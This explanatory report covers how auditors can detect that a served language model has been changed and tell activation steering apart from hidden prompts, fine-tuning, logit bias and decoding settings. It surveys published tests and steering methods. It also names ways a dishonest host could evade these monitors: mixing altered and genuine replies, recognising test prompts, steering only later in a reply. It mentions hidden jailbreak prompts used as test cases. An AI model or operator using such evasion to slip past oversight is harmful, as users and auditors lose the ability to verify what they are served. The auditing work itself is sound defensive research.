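# How to tell activation steering from other causes of a change in a language model's behaviour

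## What can change a served model's behaviour, and where does steering act?

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Serving software uses these probabilities to draw one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most users send their messages to a company that runs the model on its servers. The company controls the text that reaches the model, the weights (the numbers fixed in training), the intermediate results of the computation, and how the software picks each token, while the user normally sees only the reply.

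Activation steering is one of several possible causes of a change in a served model's behaviour. The operator alters the model's internal state while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, without changing the prompt or the weights. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that some of the literature also calls instructions and prompt engineering "steering", but itself reserves the term for vectors injected during inference. Only this narrower sense is useful here, because the task is to distinguish such vectors from other causes, including prompts.

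A deviation is a systematic difference between a served model and a reference model on the same inputs. The reference model can be the published weights run by the auditor or the same service at an earlier date. Detection means showing that a deviation exists, and attribution means showing what caused it. Attribution is harder because quite different interventions can produce the same deviation.

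We use one example throughout. A developer publishes a model's weights, and a hosting company offers the model over the internet. Users notice that the hosted model mentions bridges too often. When asked how to spend a free afternoon, it suggests walking across a suspension bridge, and when asked for a chilli recipe, it adds a remark about cable tension. An auditor downloads a clean copy of the published weights, asks it the same questions, and sees hardly any mention of bridges. The auditor now needs to find out what the host did.

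### One request, stage by stage

The table lists each possible cause at the stage where it acts as the model processes the request "How should I spend a free afternoon?", from assembling the input to sampling a token.

| Stage | Cause | Form | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hidden system prompt | x' = [s'; r; u] | An instruction to mention bridges |
| Input | Retrieval injection | x' = [s; r'; u] | Search results about bridges |
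| Weights | Fine-tuning | W' = W + ΔW | Further training on bridge texts |
| Weights | Fine-tuning through an adapter | W' = W + BA | The same, stored as a small add-on |
| Weights | Quantization | W' = Q(W) | Rounding, with no topic of its own |
| Residual stream | Activation steering | h' = h + λv | A "bridge" vector added at some layer |
| Logits | Logit bias | z' = z + b | A bonus for the token "bridge" |
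| Drawing | Decoding parameters | p = softmax(z/T), then cut-offs | Settings that reward repetition |

The service first assembles the input x by joining the system prompt s, any retrieved documents r and the user's text u into one sequence of tokens. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compares steering with a prompt that tells the model to work baseball into every response and then gives the actual task. A host could put a similar instruction about bridges in the system prompt and never show it to the user. Retrieved documents might have the same effect by accident, for example if a broken search index returns pages on civil engineering for every query.

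The model then turns the tokens into vectors. In the notation of Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an embedding layer E produces the first activations, A₁ = E(X). Each later block computes A_ℓ = B_ℓ(A_{ℓ−1}), and a readout R turns the last activations into scores for the next token. At each token position, a running vector h, called the residual stream, passes from layer to layer. *VIAS* (2026) describes each layer as reading from and writing to this stream, so that an edit to it changes what the model does next. Information moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the model's internal state at "bar" must be identical because that position has no access to later words.

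Weights affect the computation in every block. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. The common LoRA adapter restricts ΔW to a product of two thin matrices, BA, which leaves fewer parameters to train. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, rounding each one to a nearby value on a coarser grid. Rounding errors aren't tied to any topic, so quantization is a poor explanation for a change specific to bridges. But it slightly shifts many probabilities, so an auditor who tests for any difference at all may well find the effect of rounding first and mistake it for the change users complained about.

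Steering acts on h itself. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the two kinds of fine-tuning by what each adds to a layer's output. A weight change adds ΔW·h, which depends on what the model is processing, while a steering vector adds λv, which is the same for any text. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the paper's formulas give about 16.8 million altered numbers for full fine-tuning, 65,536 for an adapter of rank 8, and 4,096 for a steering vector. Steering and weight changes are less distinct than the table suggests, since an operator can also write the vector into the weights as a change to the layer's bias term.

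The readout at the end of the stack produces the logits z, one score per token in the vocabulary. A logit bias adds a fixed amount to chosen scores. Because the software exponentiates the scores to obtain probabilities, a bias of 3 on "bridge" multiplies that token's odds against every unbiased token by about 20. The bias applies to that token, not to the concept of a bridge, so it doesn't raise the score of "viaduct" unless the host lists that token too.

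The server's sampling settings act last, when it draws the next token. Temperature T divides the logits, and a low value makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p. Penalties adjust tokens that have already appeared. None of these settings is specific to a topic either, but a negative frequency penalty can amplify a topic that came up by chance. *Source code for vllm.sampling_params*, from nm-vllm, a variant of the open-source serving engine vLLM, defines a frequency penalty that encourages the model to repeat tokens when its value is below zero. The order in which an engine applies these settings also matters. *Sampling parameters*, the manual page of another engine, lists temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or the related min-p, then the penalties. An auditor who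 copies the host's settings into software that applies them in a different order may sample from a different distribution and see a deviation even though the host has changed nothing.

The software appends the drawn token to the input and the loop starts again, so a change at one stage can affect the other stages on later tokens. Suppose a logit bias forces the word "bridge" into the first sentence. The unaltered layers then process a text about a bridge and continue it as an unmodified model would, with words such as "river" and "engineer" that the bias didn't target. The stages are easiest to tell apart at the first token of the reply, before any of the model's own output has entered the input.

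### Where a steering vector comes from

The usual recipe is subtraction. The operator collects two sets of prompts, P with the wanted concept and N without it, runs both through the model, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) writes the result as

v = (1/|P|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|N|) Σ h(x⁻),

where the first sum runs over the prompts in P and the second over those in N. For bridges, P might hold a hundred sentences about bridges and N a hundred about other things. Whatever the two sets share on average, such as the language and ordinary grammar, cancels in the subtraction. What remains points, with luck, from "not about bridges" towards "about bridges".

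The two sets of prompts used to build a vector seldom differ in only one respect. *AutoLexSteer* lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task among the other differences that the vector can pick up. If the host took its sentences about bridges from an encyclopaedia and the others from chat logs, the steered model may write more like an encyclopaedia as well as mention bridges more often. *VIAS* adds that vectors built for different values can point in nearly the same direction. For both reasons, even an auditor who obtained the vector would not necessarily know what its maker intended it to do.

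*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early statement of activation steering, needs only one pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the main later variants. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention works on attention heads, the components through which one position draws on earlier ones, rather than on the full residual stream. It trains a small classifier on each head to separate true from false answers, then shifts only the heads that predict best. Another method finds the main axis of variation in the differences between paired activations.

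The other route starts without any concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns to take a model's activations apart and put them together again. Its encoder maps the activation vector to a much longer list of numbers, called features. Its decoder rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature:

ĥ = c + Σ aᵢ(h) dᵢ.

Here aᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, dᵢ is its direction, and c is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so only a few features respond to any token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least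 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest network responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and images. The direction dᵢ of such a feature can be used directly as the steering vector v.

The features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. A host with an open-weight model may be able to skip most of this work by using a published autoencoder. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released ready-made autoencoders for two widely used models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and the auditor can download them too.

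*AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods with prompting on two small Gemma models. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on how well it followed the instruction and on whether the target concept was present, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-of-means vectors 0.239 and autoencoder features 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the autoencoder figure. They used labelled data to choose and label features, tuned the strength for each feature separately, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result, but still scored below prompting. A host that only wants a model to mention bridges more often can achieve this more reliably with a sentence in the system prompt than with a vector, so before other evidence is considered, a hidden prompt is more likely than steering. A host might still prefer steering because it leaves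 no text in the input for the model to recite.

### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Once the operator has a vector, they can apply it by addition or clamping. Addition is simpler and computes h' = h + λv, with the same λ at every position it affects. Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value α. In the procedure Jørgensen and Hansen describe, which follows Templeton and colleagues, the software encodes h into features, decodes them, and sets aside the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It then sets the chosen feature to α, decodes again, and adds back the part it set aside.

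Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything in this procedure cancels, and what remains is

h' = h + (α − a(h)) d,

where a(h) is the feature's natural activity at that position and d its direction. Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that adjusts itself. Take α = 10. At a token in the chilli recipe, where the bridge feature is silent, clamping adds 10 units of d. At a token in a sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge, where the feature already stands at 4, it adds 6. Plain addition with λ = 10 would add 10 in both places and push the second one to 14. On text that has nothing to do with bridges the two methods coincide. They come apart only where the topic is already present, and there clamping is the gentler of the two as long as α lies above the feature's natural level.

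Descriptions of real systems often don't make clear whether steering added a feature's direction or clamped the feature, so a statement that a provider "turned up a feature" doesn't establish which formula the provider used. *AxBench* adds autoencoder directions and notes that Templeton and colleagues clamp them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes adding a constant in the direction of a feature, but refers readers to the earlier work for the precise implementation.

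Strength matters more than the choice of formula. In *Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic varied the strength of 29 features between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The scale depends on the model and autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen searched between 100 and 575 on theirs, so a value of λ or α means little on its own. Methods also differ in which token positions they steer. Anthropic applied the change to the whole prompt, including the user's question, so steering also affects how the model processes the question. The original 2023 method adds its vector at a single token position, while Beaglehole and colleagues steer every position at every layer. All of these methods count as steering, but there is no reason to expect them to leave identical traces.

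### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known public demonstration of steering was *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anyone could talk to it for 24 hours in May 2024. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It was also likely to say that it looked like the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same confusion of identity when they clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value.

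Anthropic said it had produced the behaviour by changing the model's internal activations. It had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt, or done any fine-tuning in the usual sense. This is a rare case in which the public knows both the behaviour and its cause, and it knows the cause because Anthropic announced it. A system prompt telling the model to be obsessed with a bridge could also have produced the replies about the toll and the lovesick car, and a reader who saw the transcripts without the announcement would have had little reason to suspect a change to the activations.

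Serving a steered model doesn't require a large laboratory either. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) added steering to vLLM through forward hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer finishes its work. This cut experiments from several hours with the usual research tools to tens of minutes. A serving engine keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, but when this one had to recompute them, it did so without the steering. This matters for detection because a host with a similar set-up could unintentionally serve a model whose fixation weakens partway through a reply. *EasySteer* (2025) builds steering into the same engine as a module and can fetch features directly from Neuronpedia, a public collection. There is commercial interest too. A system card quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) listed steering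 vectors among safeguards that users would not see, a policy Anthropic then withdrew.

### What the auditor can see

How much an auditor can work out about the bridge case depends on their access. With text-only access, the auditor sees only the generated words and has to infer what produced them. Random sampling makes this harder, and the main remedy is to ask many questions, each many times.

With log-probability access, the service also returns the log probabilities of some or all candidate tokens. The auditor can then see that "bridge" had a probability of 4% at a point where the clean copy gives it 0.1%, even if the word was never sampled. This removes much of the sampling noise and lets the auditor observe one stage closer to the cause. The auditor still cannot directly observe the prompt, the weights or the residual stream, which all act earlier, and sees only their combined effect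 on the scores.

Internal access means that the auditor can inspect the running system's assembled prompt, weights, activations and serving code. Hosts rarely grant this to outsiders. The clean copy gives the auditor complete internal access to the reference model, but not to the served one.

The auditor can experiment on the clean copy by giving it a bridge prompt, training a bridge adapter, adding a bridge vector or raising the logit of "bridge", and then compare each version's output with that of the host's service. A close match shows that the change could produce the behaviour, but not that the host used it, because a different change may match just as well.

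## How can an outsider establish that the model has changed at all?

The auditor in the bridge case asks the host and the clean copy the same questions and gets different answers. This proves little by itself, because the clean copy also gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation between a model's replies to the same prompt is deliberate. At any temperature above zero, the server draws each token at random, and a different token early in the reply can change everything after it. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly gave two models the same prompts and got a new answer on nearly every run at a temperature of 0.7.

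An auditor can ask for a temperature of zero, which makes the server take the most likely token every time, but some variation remains. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A serving engine processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up such sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Other users' requests can therefore shift the auditor's logits slightly, which can change the server's choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

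In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to vLLM 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. When they made the engine add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all the completions were identical, though inference was slower. LMSYS built on that work to offer deterministic serving in its own engine, SGLang, but hosts don't have to use it.

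Hardware and software also cause differences in output. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, run locally and always taking the most likely token, with that of several commercial services on 100 questions. The outputs never matched exactly, so an auditor who treated any mismatch as proof of tampering would have accused every service.

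Every test needs a noise floor, the amount by which the reference model differs from itself under realistic conditions. Suppose the reference model mentions bridges in 2 of 200 answers on Monday and in 5 of 200 on Tuesday. If the host's model mentions them in 7, that is unremarkable, but 60 would need explaining. The auditor should measure the floor under conditions like the host's. Nicholson found that, at temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for a model behind an API and 9% for one on a local machine. These were different models, so the set-up may not account for the whole gap, but an auditor who measures on a local machine could easily get too low a floor.

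### The same distribution or not

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the auditor's problem as a two-sample test. Let P be the reference model's distribution over replies to a given set of prompts, and Q the host's. The auditor draws a sample from each and tests the null hypothesis that P = Q. The test's false-alarm rate α, usually 5% or 1%, is how often it rejects P = Q when the two are equal. Its power is how often it rejects P = Q when they differ. A failure to reject doesn't show that the models are the same, since the sample may have been too small or the prompts badly chosen.

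The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of test. If the host added a steering vector on the first day, comparing the service with its own earlier answers will not reveal it, because those answers were steered too. The auditor can detect it only by comparing the service with a copy of the model run from the published weights. A closed model has no published weights, so the auditor can detect only changes made after monitoring began.

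Simpler checks detect changes poorly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. When asked what they were, models gave at most a family name and a developer, and a system prompt telling a model to be a different one usually changed the answer. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

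### Comparing samples of text

The difficulty with comparing P and Q directly is the number of possible replies. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, and two samples of a few hundred replies may not share a single one. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how similar replies are, using a function k that counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the distributions is then

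MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(y, w)],

where y and y′ are replies from the reference model and w and w′ are replies from the host. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from one distribution, the terms cancel. If the host's chilli recipes keep drifting towards cables, they resemble one another more than they resemble the clean copy's recipes, and the distance is positive.

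The auditor can use a permutation test to decide whether a distance is large. They pool all the replies, shuffle them, split them into two random groups and compute the distance again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. Shuffled groups differ only by chance, so their distances give a measure of the noise floor from the data.

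In simulations, Gao and colleagues prompted five Llama and Mistral models with sets of 25 Wikipedia fragments in five languages and took 50-token continuations. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions (a watermark slightly favours some tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text). It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original. It also detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This makes a change easier to detect but its cause harder to identify, because a deviation on one subject doesn't mean that the host trained the model on that subject.

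"Model Equality Testing" audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, covering four Llama models hosted by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as legitimate and flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of the published weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, and they looked less varied than they should have been. A lower temperature could reduce variety, but so could other changes, and the distance alone can't show which one was made.

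Cai and colleagues found the method less effective. On smaller models, its power against 8-bit versions stayed below 20% and was often close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. It did better on larger models, but a host could avoid detection by mixing replies from the original and 8-bit versions. When only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version, power fell to about the false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues computed p-values by permutation, which can reduce power, but Gao and colleagues had checked that this left the trends in their own results unchanged. The disagreement over small models remains unexplained.

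### Ranking each reply against the clean copy

The kernel test uses only the text that the two models produce, even though the auditor can run one of them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of that access. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the host and 100 from the clean copy, then uses the clean copy to score all 101. At each position in a reply, the auditor ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely under the clean copy and notes the rank of the token that actually appears. The score s is the average logarithm of these ranks, so replies with less predictable tokens score higher.

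Next comes the percentile of the host's reply among the m = 100 replies from the clean copy:

r = (1/m) · (number of replies with a lower score + U · number of ties),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If the host runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this. It sorts the n percentiles and compares the i-th with its expected place:

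ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

In the bridge case, the word "cable" in a chilli recipe might rank several thousandth in the clean copy's ordering. Replies containing such words fall near the 100th percentile, and over enough prompts the percentiles cluster there.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent a share of requests to an altered model, varied the share from none to all, and averaged the statistical power over that range. A test that could not detect the alteration would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

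| Change made by the host | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma, Llama, Mistral | 0.392, 0.642, 0.586 | 0.214, 0.625, 0.500 |
| 8-bit Gemma, Llama, Mistral | 0.049, 0.132, 0.049 | 0.043, 0.158, 0.090 |
| Hidden jailbreaking prompt (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Neither the rank test nor the kernel test reliably detected 8-bit quantization. Hidden system prompts were easy to detect, but the three in the experiment were jailbreaks, which tell the model to drop its safety rules and so change the whole character of its replies. A mild instruction to mention bridges now and then would presumably be harder to detect. The rank test was better than the kernel test at detecting changes to temperature and top-p, and it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass.

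As a control, Zhu and colleagues compared each model with itself on a different type of graphics processor. The rank test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and the kernel test in 8% to 14%, so a change of hardware alone pushed both above the intended 5%. The kernel test also rejected Hugging Face's hosted Mistral in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 19%. The service was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one place, and the kernel test compares replies place by place. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the kernel test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

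The rank test is hard for a dishonest host to distinguish from normal traffic, because it needs only one request per prompt and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. Its main restriction is that the auditor must be able to run the genuine model.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Where a service returns log-probabilities, far less data is enough. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat this N times at two dates, or on two services. Since the service returns only the top few candidates, a token is sometimes missing from a response, and they then fill in the lowest value that the response does contain. For each token i they average the log-probability on each side, giving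 ā₁(i) and ā₂(i). The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over the n tokens seen:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.90 and −3.10 in one week and −0.55, −1.60 and −3.10 in the next. The mean absolute difference is then S = (0.15 + 0.30 + 0)/3 = 0.15. Whether that is large depends on how much log-probabilities vary between requests. For example, the log-probabilities in GPT-4.1's answers to "x" fluctuated around stable averages for two weeks. As with the kernel distance, a permutation test on the 2N pooled responses determines whether the difference is larger than this noise would explain.

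The TinyChange benchmark measures how sensitive a test is to changes in a model. It produces 58 altered versions of each model, from barely changed to badly damaged. Some are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, either on all weights or through a LoRA adapter. Others have random noise added to every weight, or have a fraction of their weights removed, from about a thousandth up to all of them. Five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 versions.

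The authors summarised each test by its AUC, here the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, the kernel test 0.670, and a comparison of scores on 100 algebra questions 0.878. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with the kernel test and $332 with the algebra questions. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Changes made with adapters were hard to detect with any of the tests, which the authors attribute to how little adapters move the weights. After one step on the smallest model, the adapter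 had moved them about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning had.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens rose or fell by a geometric average factor of about 2.7, so the survey probably missed many changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. The survey still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but roughly four-fifths of the monitored endpoints served such models. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

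Nobody has confirmed what the changes were. When asked about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. In one case the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens, and no change to the model.

The method's main weakness is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) did. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, seven returned at least one log-probability per token and four, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, returned none. These policies change quickly. Nebius was among the four, yet it supplied 36 of the endpoints in the later OpenRouter survey. In September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse requests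 for fewer than 16 output tokens on its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive. A dishonest host could also easily recognise the test, because it sends the letter "x" every hour.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Much of the same group later found a way to approach this sensitivity with text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts at which two tokens are tied for first place, which they call Border Inputs. If the logits of two leading tokens differ by Δ, the one ahead has probability

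p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T))

at temperature T, ignoring all other tokens. At an exact tie, p is 0.5 at every temperature. Now let a small change to the model open a gap of Δ = 0.01. At T = 1, p becomes 0.5025, and the auditor would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice reliably. At T = 0.001, p becomes 0.99995, and a handful will do. An ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a wide margin, gives the same token before and after the change and reveals nothing. The authors prove a general version of this: as the temperature falls to zero, the signal from a small change vanishes if one token leads and grows without limit if two or more are tied, for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

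Exact ties occur in practice because the server rounds its logits and batching noise tips near-ties either way, though they should almost never occur among real numbers. This test therefore depends partly on the noise that interferes with the other tests, and a host that switched to fully deterministic serving might leave the auditor with few such prompts.

To find Border Inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The auditor then samples each one 50 times to record which tokens appear. Later checks need only three samples each from five prompts. The auditor averages the results over the five prompts because, when two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, three samples from one prompt will all show the same token a quarter of the time, which looks just like a broken tie.

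With this design, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 on nine models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The kernel test, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. A search for usable prompts on 131 commercial endpoints succeeded for 73% to 78% of them, depending on how extensive the search was. Over 23 days of monitoring, the method detected eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints from an earlier selection. One of these changes matches an entry in Together AI's changelog, which records that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. That match makes this better evidence than the earlier survey could offer.

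### Steering is missing from the test cases

None of these four tests identifies the cause of a change. Chauvin and colleagues say they don't try to separate causes, because any systematic change matters to users who need a stable service. Any of their 37 suspected changes could have come from an update to the weights, a new system prompt, different hardware or a steering vector.

None of the four papers tried its test on a steered model. TinyChange contains fine-tuned, noised and pruned versions of models, and the work on Border Inputs used the same kinds. Gao and colleagues tested quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning and replacement with a different model, and Zhu and colleagues also tested hidden prompts and decoding settings.

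No outside test, including the newer ones, appears to have been tried on a steered model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, reduce false alarms by first adjusting for a single effective temperature, which absorbs many harmless differences between honest hosts. All 26 honest endpoints passed their audit, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a host that in 10% of cases substituted another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) separated all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models with 250 requests per audit, but those results cover only complete replacement of one model by another. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deals with steering, but it fine-tunes a model to detect vectors in its own activations, which a customer can't do to someone else's service.

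The existing tests would probably detect strong steering. A vector added at every position changes the scores of nearly all tokens, including the first one after "x", and a vector strong enough to put bridges into a chilli recipe should change them by much more than rounding does. But nobody has published the tests' power to detect steering, or the smallest steering strength they can detect.

The one-token tests would miss some changes. A host could start steering only after the first token of the reply, or only when the user asks about leisure. Log-probability tracking could also miss a logit bias. If "bridge" has a probability of one in a million after the letter "x", a bias of 3 raises it to about 20 in a million and barely changes the log-probabilities of the leading tokens. A clear deviation on ordinary questions but none on "x" is therefore modest evidence that the change acts late,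 or only on certain words or subjects.

### When the judge has changed and the model hasn't

All four tests compare outputs directly. Many auditors and companies instead have a second language model, called a judge, score each reply, and they track the average score. In the bridge case, the judge might rate how prominent bridges are in each reply from 0 to 4. A word count would be more stable, but it would miss the remark about cable tension. The judge is usually a commercial model too, and its provider may update it. If the new version gives higher ratings to the same replies, the average will rise even though the model under test hasn't changed.

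To tell a change in the model from a change in the judge, Li (2026) uses a fixed set of old replies that people have already rated, called anchors, in *Who Drifted*. The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals. The host cannot alter these replies or their human ratings, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

The monitor also has to cope with being run continuously. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated independently every hour, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within a day. Li found that a common practice, a significance test rerun on a moving window after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by

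1 + λ(q − g),

where q is the average gap between judge and human ratings at the start, g is the gap just observed, and λ is a bet that the monitor chose beforehand. (A second stake bets in the opposite direction.) If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often anyone looks.

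A similar stake tracks the scores of new replies. If only this stake raises an alarm, the monitor attributes the change to the system. If the stake on the anchors raises an alarm first, or within a set number of replies afterwards, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. Li tested this on 1,498 rated replies by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another midway. With 200 anchors, one rescored at every fifth step, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors, one rescored at every twentieth step, it detected the change in only 4. It never wrongly attributed the change to the system, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the new judge was more lenient and the alarm for new replies responds only to falling scores.

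Li ran a fairer test by instructing the judge to mark more strictly. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and identified the system in the other ten. The system had also become worse in half of the runs, but "judge" still counts as the correct verdict there because a changed judge's scores can't show whether the system changed too. To find out, the auditor would have to repair or replace the judge and rescore the stored replies.

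## What does steering look like in the text a model writes?

Once a test shows that the host's model differs from the clean copy, the auditor can look for the cause in the model's replies. One possible sign of steering is fluent answers that keep returning to one subject, as Golden Gate Claude's did with the Golden Gate Bridge. A weaker steering vector might only have made it mention bridges slightly more often, and a much stronger one would have made its answers unreadable.

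### From a slight tilt to gibberish

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what a difference-of-means vector does as its strength λ increases. In a model simple enough to solve exactly, steering gives each token z the new probability

p_λ(z) ∝ p₀(z) · e^(λM(z)),

where p₀ is the old probability and ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after texts about the concept minus its average after the other texts used to build the vector.

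Suppose "bridge" starts at 0.1% with M = 2, "river" at 1% with M = 1, and all other tokens have M = 0. At λ = 2, "bridge" reaches 5% and "river" 7%. At λ = 3 they are at 25% and 13%, and at λ = 5 they are at 90% and 6%. "River" becomes more likely at first and then less likely, because "bridge" takes a growing share of the probability. Most tokens follow this pattern, and only those with the highest M keep rising. Moderate steering should therefore bring in many related words, such as "river", "cable" and "engineer", while strong steering should narrow them to a few.

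Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven real language models. At each strength they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. The share of replies with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, barely moving at low strengths, then climbing steeply and levelling off. At low strengths, the probabilities may already have shifted while the new words are still too rare to appear in a sample, so an auditor who sees only text could miss a shift that log-probabilities would reveal.

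They measured the damage by cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on a million tokens from the web. When λ is small, the damage grows with the square of λ, so halving the strength cuts it to about a quarter. The gain in the concept's probability, by the formula above, is roughly proportional to λ in the same range. A host that steers gently therefore gives up some of the effect but avoids most of the damage, which makes the steering harder to recognise from clumsy text.

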